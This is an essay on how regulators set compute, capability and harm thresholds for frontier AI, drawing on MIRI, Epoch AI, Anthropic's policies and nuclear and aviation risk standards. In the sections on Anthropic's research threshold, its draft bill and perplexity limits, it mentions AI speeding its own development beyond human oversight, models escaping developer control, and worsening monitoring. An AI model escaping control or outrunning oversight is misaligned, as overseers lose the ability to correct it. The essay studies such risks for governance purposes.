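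An anchor is appealing because it rests on experience. Nobody can say what an untrained model will do, whereas by October 2023 the public had used GPT-4 for seven months. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and for many other models the only figure is an outside estimate. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

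Anchors also become less informative over time. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cites research that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. That is a reduction of about 30 times over the three years from the executive order to December 2026. If the rate held, a developer could now match GPT-4 with roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. A developer who used as much compute as GPT-4 did would get a far stronger model, and GPT-4's clean record would be very little evidence about that model's safety.

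The biggest training runs also no longer reliably produce the most capable models. Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A regulator who set the threshold by the largest known run would have based it on a model that was not the strongest, and might have missed GPT-5, which OpenAI classed as High in biology.

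Anchoring a threshold to existing models is most useful for excluding numbers. In 2023 it gave a good reason to reject 10^22 FLOP, because many models trained with that much compute were in use and none had caused a catastrophe. It could not justify choosing between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator who relies on it needs a new anchor every year or so.

### Aiming for a number of covered models

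A regulator might instead start from its own capacity. If its staff can read filings from 30 developers a year and follow up properly on a few, it can set the threshold to cover about 30 developers. This is a reasonable approach because a threshold that covers more models than staff can examine does little more than require paperwork. The regulator would need to forecast how many models will cross each possible threshold.

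Epoch AI published such a forecast in May 2025. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. They assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier. They then estimated how many notable models would appear each year, drew that many from the distribution, and counted those above 10^26 FLOP.

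| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current projects | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investors expect widespread automation | About $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast looked less than two years ahead, yet its high estimate for 2027 was eight times its low one. A legislator who wanted to cover 30 models in 2027 could have set the threshold at 10^26, based on the median scenario, and ended up covering as few as 10 or as many as 80.

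The figures also depend on how Epoch AI counts models. It counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, appear as a single model. A law that treated every released variant as a new model would cover more. The forecast also includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for instance because of wide use, high cost or strong results. This makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at 10^23, because Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level and considered only 156 of them notable. The projections therefore underestimate the workload that a low threshold would create.

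Even the number of current models above a threshold is uncertain. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and listed another 22 that were probably below it but might not be. Of the 33, only Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) had numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It gave no number for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

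The trend became less clear in 2026. A July 2026 summary of Epoch AI's data lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, and puts growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Grok 3 had already reached almost the same size in February 2025, and 17 months of fivefold annual growth should have produced a run about ten times larger. Developers may have stopped disclosing their biggest runs, or may have spent the compute on experiments and reinforcement learning instead. A regulator without the power to require reports can't tell which. The Center for Data Innovation was still using the 2025 projection in August 2026, when it complained that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred.

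A growing number of models above the threshold doesn't necessarily mean the threshold has failed. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of 2030 will match one trained with about 2 × 10^28 operations when Grok 3 came out. A legislature that raised the threshold to keep the list short would exempt models far stronger than any that existed when it passed the law. Whether it should do so depends on how dangerous those models are, which the number of models above the threshold doesn't measure.

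A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steady. On Epoch AI's median projection, 11 models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 235 above 10^26. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25, which lies between the European and American thresholds. The weakness of this approach is that a company's legal duties can shrink because a rival trained a much larger model, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

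### Finding the smallest dangerous model

The most direct evidence would come from models found to have a dangerous ability. A regulator would find the model with the least training compute among all those that passed a test for, say, giving novices real help with a biological weapon, and set the threshold at or below that amount. The regulator could then cite that model if a company asked for the reason behind the threshold.

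Basing a compute threshold on test results requires knowing a model's test result and its compute, and the public rarely has both. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies rarely publish how much compute those models used. Outside estimates are least reliable for these models because long inference raises their scores. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores for this reason. A law requiring developers to report both facts to the regulator would fill the gap within a year or two, which is a good reason to start with a light reporting duty.

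The compute needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by only six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The entry does not compare their training compute, but older open models near the frontier used relatively little. MIRI lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both well under the European threshold.

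The highest defensible threshold is therefore the least compute at which someone has found a dangerous ability, and a sensible threshold is lower. Suppose the smallest model to pass a weapons test used 5 × 10^25 operations, and the legislature expects its law to stand unamended for two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, another developer could reach the same ability by the end of that period with a ninth of the compute, or about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would be right at enactment but would miss that developer's model.

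This approach gives no number until some model has the ability. MIRI explains that scaling laws, which companies use to predict the results of a large training run from small ones, do not help much here. They predict a model's error, and someone still has to connect that figure to an ability such as designing a pathogen. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which are improving quickly. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models was an attempt to set a number for one danger in advance, and Hooker's example of xTrimoPGLM suggests how hard that is.

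Together with anchoring, the search can still give a range for the threshold. The floor is the largest scale with a long clean record, provided the record is recent enough to reflect current algorithms, and the ceiling is the smallest scale at which a danger has appeared. A legislature can pick a round number between the two without having to prove that it is the only correct one.

### Weighing the costs of both errors

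None of the approaches so far accounts for the cost of the law. A threshold set too low imposes what the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, while one set too high leaves dangerous models unexamined. If a legislature can put rough values on both harms, it can add them for each candidate threshold and choose the one with the lowest total.

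The figures in this example are invented. Overseeing a model costs $2 million and would halve the damage from a $5 billion catastrophe, averting $2.5 billion. The expected value of overseeing a model is therefore $2.5 billion multiplied by the chance that the model would cause the catastrophe, minus the $2 million.

| Training compute | Models | Chance of harm from each | Expected harm averted per model | Net benefit per model | Net benefit of the whole band |
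|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 300 | 0.01% | $0.25 million | −$1.75 million | −$525 million |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 60 | 0.1% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $30 million |
| Above 10^26 | 20 | 1% | $25 million | $23 million | $460 million |

A threshold at 10^26 covers only the 20 largest models and has an expected net benefit of $460 million. Lowering it to 10^25 adds the middle band of models and raises the net benefit to $490 million. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 300 models whose oversight costs more than it is expected to save, and the net benefit falls to minus $35 million.

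The middle line, 10^25, looks best, but only by a small margin. Oversight pays for itself when the chance of harm is at least $2 million divided by $2.5 billion, or 0.08%, and the estimate for the middle band is only slightly higher, at 0.1%. If the true chance is half that estimate, overseeing each of the band's 60 models loses $0.75 million, the total for a line at 10^25 drops to $415 million, and 10^26 becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened accurately enough to tell one in a thousand from one in two thousand.

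By contrast, the chance of harm in the bottom band would have to be eight times higher before oversight was worth its cost. The example therefore gives strong grounds for rejecting a threshold of 10^24. A legislator could defend either 10^25 or 10^26, and the disagreement would be over one uncertain estimate, how dangerous the models between those two thresholds are.

The best threshold depends on the duty it triggers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law requires only a short report, which costs $20,000 a model and averts 1% of the harm. The break-even chance of harm is then 0.04%. The middle band's chance is well above that, and would still be above it if the true chance were half as large. A threshold of 10^25 therefore gives the best total on either estimate, though the total is about $11 million instead of $490 million. This is the arithmetic behind Heim and Koessler's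 advice to give stricter duties higher thresholds.

It also suggests that a law could use both 10^25 and 10^26, requiring a report at the lower threshold and an audit at the higher one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes one such tiered proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill from an advocacy group. Under the bill, developers of smaller models would register in advance and run benchmarks, while developers of larger models would need a safety plan and a permit.

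The example assumes that no developer trims a training run to stay just below the line, and that oversight costs only paperwork and testing, with no useful model delayed or abandoned. A real calculation would need to account for these effects, and for uncertainty about the $5 billion cost of a catastrophe, which heavily affects the result. If the catastrophe would cost $50 billion instead, the break-even chance falls to 0.008%, the bottom band is worth overseeing, and 10^24 becomes the best of the three lines by $150 million. People who disagree about where to draw the line may therefore agree about every model's chance of causing harm and differ only about how bad the harm would be.

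### The case for forbidding training above 10^24

The lowest prominent threshold comes from people who expect the worst possible harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than humans until someone knows how to do so safely. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to declare a run, get approval and accept monitoring. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, and negotiators could write exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

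The draft's threshold clearly triggers a ban rather than acting as a filter. It sits well below the frontier, although MIRI does not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above 10^24, and MIRI estimates that a run at that level costs around a million dollars. Heim and Koessler's advice suggests the opposite approach, since a ban is the strictest duty and should have the highest threshold.

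MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI, such as a superintelligence or one that can do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, and points out that OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

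MIRI also expected a treaty to take one to two years to come into force. Algorithms would improve in that time, so a run of 10^24 operations would produce a stronger model than it did at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the proposed limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, closing that gap would take about 15 months, which is close to the delay MIRI expected. The limit is therefore roughly the scale at which a developer could still, on the day the treaty took effect, produce a model about as good as those in use when MIRI proposed it, which makes the number less arbitrary than it first looks.

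Practical limits keep the thresholds from being set even lower. A threshold of 10^22 operations is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while a run of 10^24 would take 730 days on the same chips, and inspectors might notice it. Ease of detection alone would favor a higher threshold, because a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. MIRI says it gave this consideration little weight.

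The argument from uncertainty has a weakness that MIRI partly concedes. If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, the danger could begin at 10^23, and the same reasoning would support a lower limit. The reason not to keep lowering the limit is that it would forbid valuable models, and MIRI acknowledges that setting it too low would leave a huge amount of value unused. MIRI also admits that 10^24 is a gamble. The gamble is that pre-treaty algorithms and data cannot turn that much compute into a superintelligence, and that the treaty's separate restrictions on algorithm research will hold. If those restrictions worked perfectly, a limit near the existing frontier would be about as safe, so the low figure is partly a safeguard in case they fail.

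In the invented example, a ban costs the developer and the public the model's whole value, instead of $2 million in oversight. At a 0.01% chance of harm, forbidding a model worth $100 million pays only if the harm would exceed $1 trillion. Most of the disasters that frontier laws describe, such as an incident with $1 billion in damage, fall far short of that. Nearly everyone would say that human extinction exceeds it, so the disagreement is about whether a model trained with 10^24 operations has any real chance of causing extinction. MIRI argues that the chance is small today and would grow unpredictably.

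People who fear the same outcome have proposed different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, of which only four set a compute limit. Those four would prohibit runs above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 operations. The two proposals at 10^27 would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, and separately above a certain processing speed. A run of 3 × 10^24 operations would be illegal under MIRI's draft, which sets the 10^24 limit, but its size alone would not trigger any duty under the two 10^27 proposals. Andrea Miotti, who is named on one of the 10^27 proposals, had earlier recommended a moratorium at 10^24 with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (2023), arguing that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute than that.

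*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* considered a threshold below the frontier and rejected it for the time being. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 operations by 2024, compared with two in 2017, and smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. This judgment was about using the threshold as a filter, and it relied on the past safety of smaller models, which becomes weaker evidence as algorithms improve.

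## Setting lines on capability, risk and harm

Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but someone must still decide which findings would require a developer to add safeguards or withhold a model. One way to justify that second threshold is to start from the harm people want to avoid and work back to something a tester can check.

### From a tolerated risk to a dangerous ability

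*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lays out this route in three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. It then builds a risk model, which traces the path from an ability to the harm. In this example, a group that wants a weapon gets access to an AI that gives good laboratory advice, the group finishes a weapon it would otherwise have failed to make, and people die. Finally, the regulator or company works out how good the advice would have to be for the risk to pass the threshold, given the safeguards in place. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold.

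The regulator can then justify the line to developers in terms of deaths. Companies' own lines mostly lacked this justification in 2024. Anthropic (2023) had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to specified abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. At a summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. This can make a line too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences.

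Setting lines on capability can also make them inconsistent. A company might accept a hundred times more risk from hacking than from pathogens without noticing, because "can write a working exploit" and "can explain how to grow a virus" have no common unit. Measuring both risks in expected deaths or dollar losses would provide one.

A risk threshold also commits a company to a limit before it knows how risky its model is. Once a model is finished and a rival is about to release its own, almost any risk starts to look acceptable. Setting the limit in advance removes that temptation, but it gives the company an incentive to underestimate the risk. If the limit is one in 10,000, the company has reason to arrive at an estimate of one in 12,000. Koessler and colleagues concede this and suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies bring in outside assessors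 and ask each to judge a single stage of an attack. Thresholds still seem worthwhile, because a reviewer can dispute a written estimate more easily than a company's unexplained sense that the risk is acceptable.

Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, so they would use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, but rely mainly on the capability threshold until the estimates improve. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who wants a weapon.

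Some critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that the makers of such technologies can't be held responsible for everything people do with them. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort law has always had to decide which consequences count. A regulator could count attacks by a model's users but not job losses.

Such decisions about scope affect how strict the limit should be. American rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. Likewise, an AI limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one for all catastrophes together. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a weapon that takes three years to build.

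For a danger that already exists, the threshold should normally cover only the increase that a model causes, but the baseline for measuring that increase is hard to choose. If every developer includes its rivals' models in the baseline, each can release a dangerous model on the grounds that the others are just as dangerous.

### How other fields chose a tolerable risk

The method only works once someone has decided how much risk to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators of aircraft, reactors, ships and hazardous cargo made that decision. Most copied another industry or country, some measured the risks that people already accept, for instance by driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits.

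The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had about a five in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the accident goal comes to about five in 10 million a year.

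Nobody can observe a risk that small by watching a plant, so the commission's staff turned the goals into limits that engineers can estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The limits are about one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of damage to the core, and one in 100,000 of a large early release of radioactivity. Core damage serves as an intermediate measure here, as a dangerous capability would for AI. The goals justified the limits, and engineers could check compliance using decades of equipment records. AI developers have no comparable records. The 0.1% itself was a judgment that such an addition was too small to matter.

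Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the plant's operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive set out this framework in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. It drew on familiar risks, such as a Briton's yearly chance of dying on the roads, which was roughly one in 10,000.

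The complaint about neighbouring cases applies less to the two limits, because a plant slightly above the lower limit has to add only the safety measures that are worth their cost. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say that it encourages excessive caution. A frontier AI law could adopt the two-limit structure without adopting the figures.

The history of the one-in-a-million figure offers little justification for it. In 1961 the statisticians Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan, who were designing animal tests for carcinogens, assumed for their calculation that a risk of one in 100 million was virtually safe. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed that number in 1973 for drug residues in meat, then adopted one in a million in 1977. Kathryn Kelly, a toxicologist who traced the figure's history in 1991, found no scientific or social basis for it.

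Food regulators used one in a million as a limit on risk over a lifetime. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators in other industries, including nuclear power and shipping, now use one in a million per year, which permits about 70 times as much risk over 70 years. Like other focal points, the number spread because it was familiar, and its meaning changed as it spread.

Familiar risk figures also give little guidance on accidents that kill many people at once, which is where AI laws need them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treated one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels treated one in a billion as unacceptable. A legislator borrowing a number for AI could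 find support for almost any figure in that range.

American courts have addressed how much evidence a regulator needs to justify such a number. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that OSHA had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk before lowering it.

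As an illustration, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. He did not require OSHA to find an exact probability or reach scientific certainty, and he allowed it to lean towards caution. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It has since used Stevens's figure of one in a thousand, measured over a working lifetime, as a benchmark for significant risk.

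The ruling interpreted one workplace law and does not stop Congress from writing a number into a statute. But it shows the weakness in arguing that the line should go as low as possible because nobody knows where the danger starts. MIRI's case for 10^24 operations is close to that argument, though MIRI can reply, as OSHA could not, that nobody could correct a mistake about superintelligence afterwards.

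### A principled line that nobody can measure

Suppose a legislature has settled the question of tolerable risk. It accepts that AI may add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance that somebody carries out a particular biological attack. Five developers offer capable models, and intelligence agencies expect two groups a year to attempt the attack. Both groups can consult all five models, and the models' contributions add up. All these figures are invented. Dividing the tolerated risk among the developers and the attempts gives each model its allowance:

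1/10,000 ÷ 5 developers ÷ 2 attempts = 1/100,000

Each model may therefore raise an attempt's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. Aviation regulators used the same kind of division to set their well-known limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each way an aircraft can fail catastrophically. They started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of such accidents to aircraft systems, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically.

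A trial comparing volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who don't would have to be impractically large to test a model against the allowance. If 1% of unaided attempts succeed, testers would have to distinguish 1% from 1.001%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), that takes about 1.6 billion people in each group. If unaided attempts never succeed, the trial could be much smaller, but 300,000 aided volunteers would still have to try and all fail before testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A more realistic trial with 100 aided volunteers, all of whom fail, shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, which is 3,000 times the allowance. The volunteers would also be doing harmless substitute tasks, since nobody can run a trial of the attack itself.

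It helps to break the attack into stages. Koessler and colleagues mention five for a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose an unaided group has a 10% chance of getting through each stage and the stages are independent. Its overall chance is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. A model that raises the chance at one stage from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance, which is exactly the increase allowed. The legislature can therefore derive a capability threshold from the risk it tolerates, and require safeguards for a model that doubles a novice's chance of completing any one stage. A trial with about 200 volunteers in each group would be enough to detect that doubling.

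But the risk threshold supports this capability threshold only if the 10% figure is right. If real attackers are more skilled than the volunteers and have a 20% chance at each stage, doubling the chance at one stage adds 32 times the allowance. To stay within the allowance, a model could raise the chance at one stage only from 20% to about 20.6%, and a trial would need some 65,000 volunteers in each group to detect that increase. A model could also exceed the allowance by helping a little at every stage. Raising the chance at each stage from 10% to 15% would pass every stage's test but add more than six times the allowance.

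The calculation therefore can't be used to certify a line, but it can reveal a bad one, such as one in a policy that calls for safeguards only when a model lets most novices finish every stage. An ability that large exceeds the allowance thousands of times over, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers would detect it.

### Anthropic's line on AI research

Companies that set capability thresholds often can't observe the thing they worry about in time. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the automation of AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can oversee it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of reaching the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings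 what previously took two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling for it to count.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock offering, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, though it had not seen the doubling in its current models. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns a forecast.

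A good reason to let forecasts count toward a threshold is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In such a case, a threshold that waits for observed progress would trigger safeguards too late.

The measured acceleration was also very close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put it below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner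 adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Because the figure was so close to the threshold, whether the models had crossed it depended mostly on how Anthropic defined the baseline.

Outsiders could examine that dispute, but they can't yet examine the forecast. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from passing on forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic therefore gained an earlier warning but lost most of the outside check. A law that copied the "expect" wording would need to give the regulator access to the forecasts, since a less scrupulous company could comply by claiming to expect no acceleration.

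The declaration is some evidence against Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that a company will avoid finding an ability that triggers duties. But Anthropic had chosen some of these duties itself. Its policy calls for it to record all critical AI development activity, pursue ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

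Anthropic also controls where the line is. The August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's list of versions shows that three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision keeps a line up to date, but a regulator who relies on a company's threshold has to check each time which one is in force.

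### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

State laws start at the other end of the risk model, with the amount of harm. California's SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois use the same test.

Earlier bills about the same disasters used other figures. California's vetoed SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 referred to 100 people or $1 billion. The death and damage figures in the present test are roughly equivalent. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million, so 50 deaths come to about $650 million. But that comparison doesn't explain why a catastrophe should start at 50 deaths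 rather than 20 or 200.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft uses the California figures. The government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or injure 50 or more people, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

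TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. The same joke could be made about any harm threshold. The test has a worse defect: it puts a number on how severe a harm must be but describes how likely it must be only in adjectives. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people and another is almost certain to kill 40. The expected toll is 0.06 deaths for the first and about 40 for the second, yet only the first could ever meet the test. The words "single incident" in the California definition cause a similar problem, because a model that helped criminals commit a thousand frauds of $5 million each would do $5 billion in damage without causing a qualifying incident.

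These gaps matter less in California, where the figures mainly determine which dangers a developer must write about. The draft would use the figures to limit the government's power to stop a model. According to TechSpot, it would also bar every other federal department from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds either. If a figure is set too high, few other authorities could suspend a dangerous model that falls below it.

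The draft's procedure would in effect raise the line further. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would also have no power to define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could adjust the line. Because the government would have to prove its case under these rules, it could probably block only models whose danger is well above the 50-death line.

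Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law", that it did not absolve companies of liability, and that it did not affect the government's other tools. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does.

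The claim about other tools is hard to reconcile with the ban TechSpot describes on suspension by other agencies, although Cimino said that national security powers and export controls would remain. The appeal to California law is also weak, because it shows only that a legislature accepted the figures for one purpose, not that they suit another, and calling for a re-evaluation in effect concedes this.

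Mowshowitz considers the figures a compromise between people who feared AI and wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks the complaint that they are too high was always valid, and that lawmakers can now judge them against real incidents, such as a recent one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also objects to Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace and chemical hazards, because some AI mistakes can't be undone. In those cases, he would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

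### Forbidding what inspectors can measure

Legal definitions that refer to a disaster can also be unenforceable if the disaster is large enough. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Hernandez (2025) criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a rule that depends on the outcome can't operate until the outcome has happened, and by then nobody is left to enforce it. Hernandez wants the law to forbid measurable precursors instead. European privacy law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security without waiting for a breach, and American export law punishes unlicensed sales of restricted software whatever the seller intended.

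Her main example is nuclear agreements, which refer to 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An inspector can check all of these. She argues that vague wording lets companies stay just inside the law while defeating most of its purpose, as multinationals do with tax. If safety researchers do not define the precursors, she expects legislators to fall back on compute and companies to design around it.

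The history supports her less than she suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities as targets for detecting diverted material. The missile figures come from a voluntary export control arrangement, and the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force. A better example is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched both sides destroy the missiles, though the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden one.

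Hernandez's basic point still holds after these corrections, since inspectors in all these cases look for an object rather than assess the risk of war. But physics ties plutonium to bombs. Eight kilograms is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that somebody could make a weapon, and better engineering changes that amount slowly, if at all. Her suggestions for AI, such as the ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people systematically, matter more than compute but are much harder to measure. An AI equivalent of plutonium would have to be something that every leading developer already measures, that tracks capability and that stays meaningful as algorithms improve.

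### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward a candidate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the passage has N tokens and the model gave probability p to each token that actually came next, then

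log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

Log-perplexity, also known as the loss, is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Developers measure log-perplexity after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be, and he expects current methods of checking models to get worse at the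 same time (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A perplexity limit still covers a model when a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed to train it, whereas a compute threshold may not. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this argument for perplexity limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A developer could therefore often tell in advance whether a run would cross the limit, which it can't do with a test of dangerous abilities.

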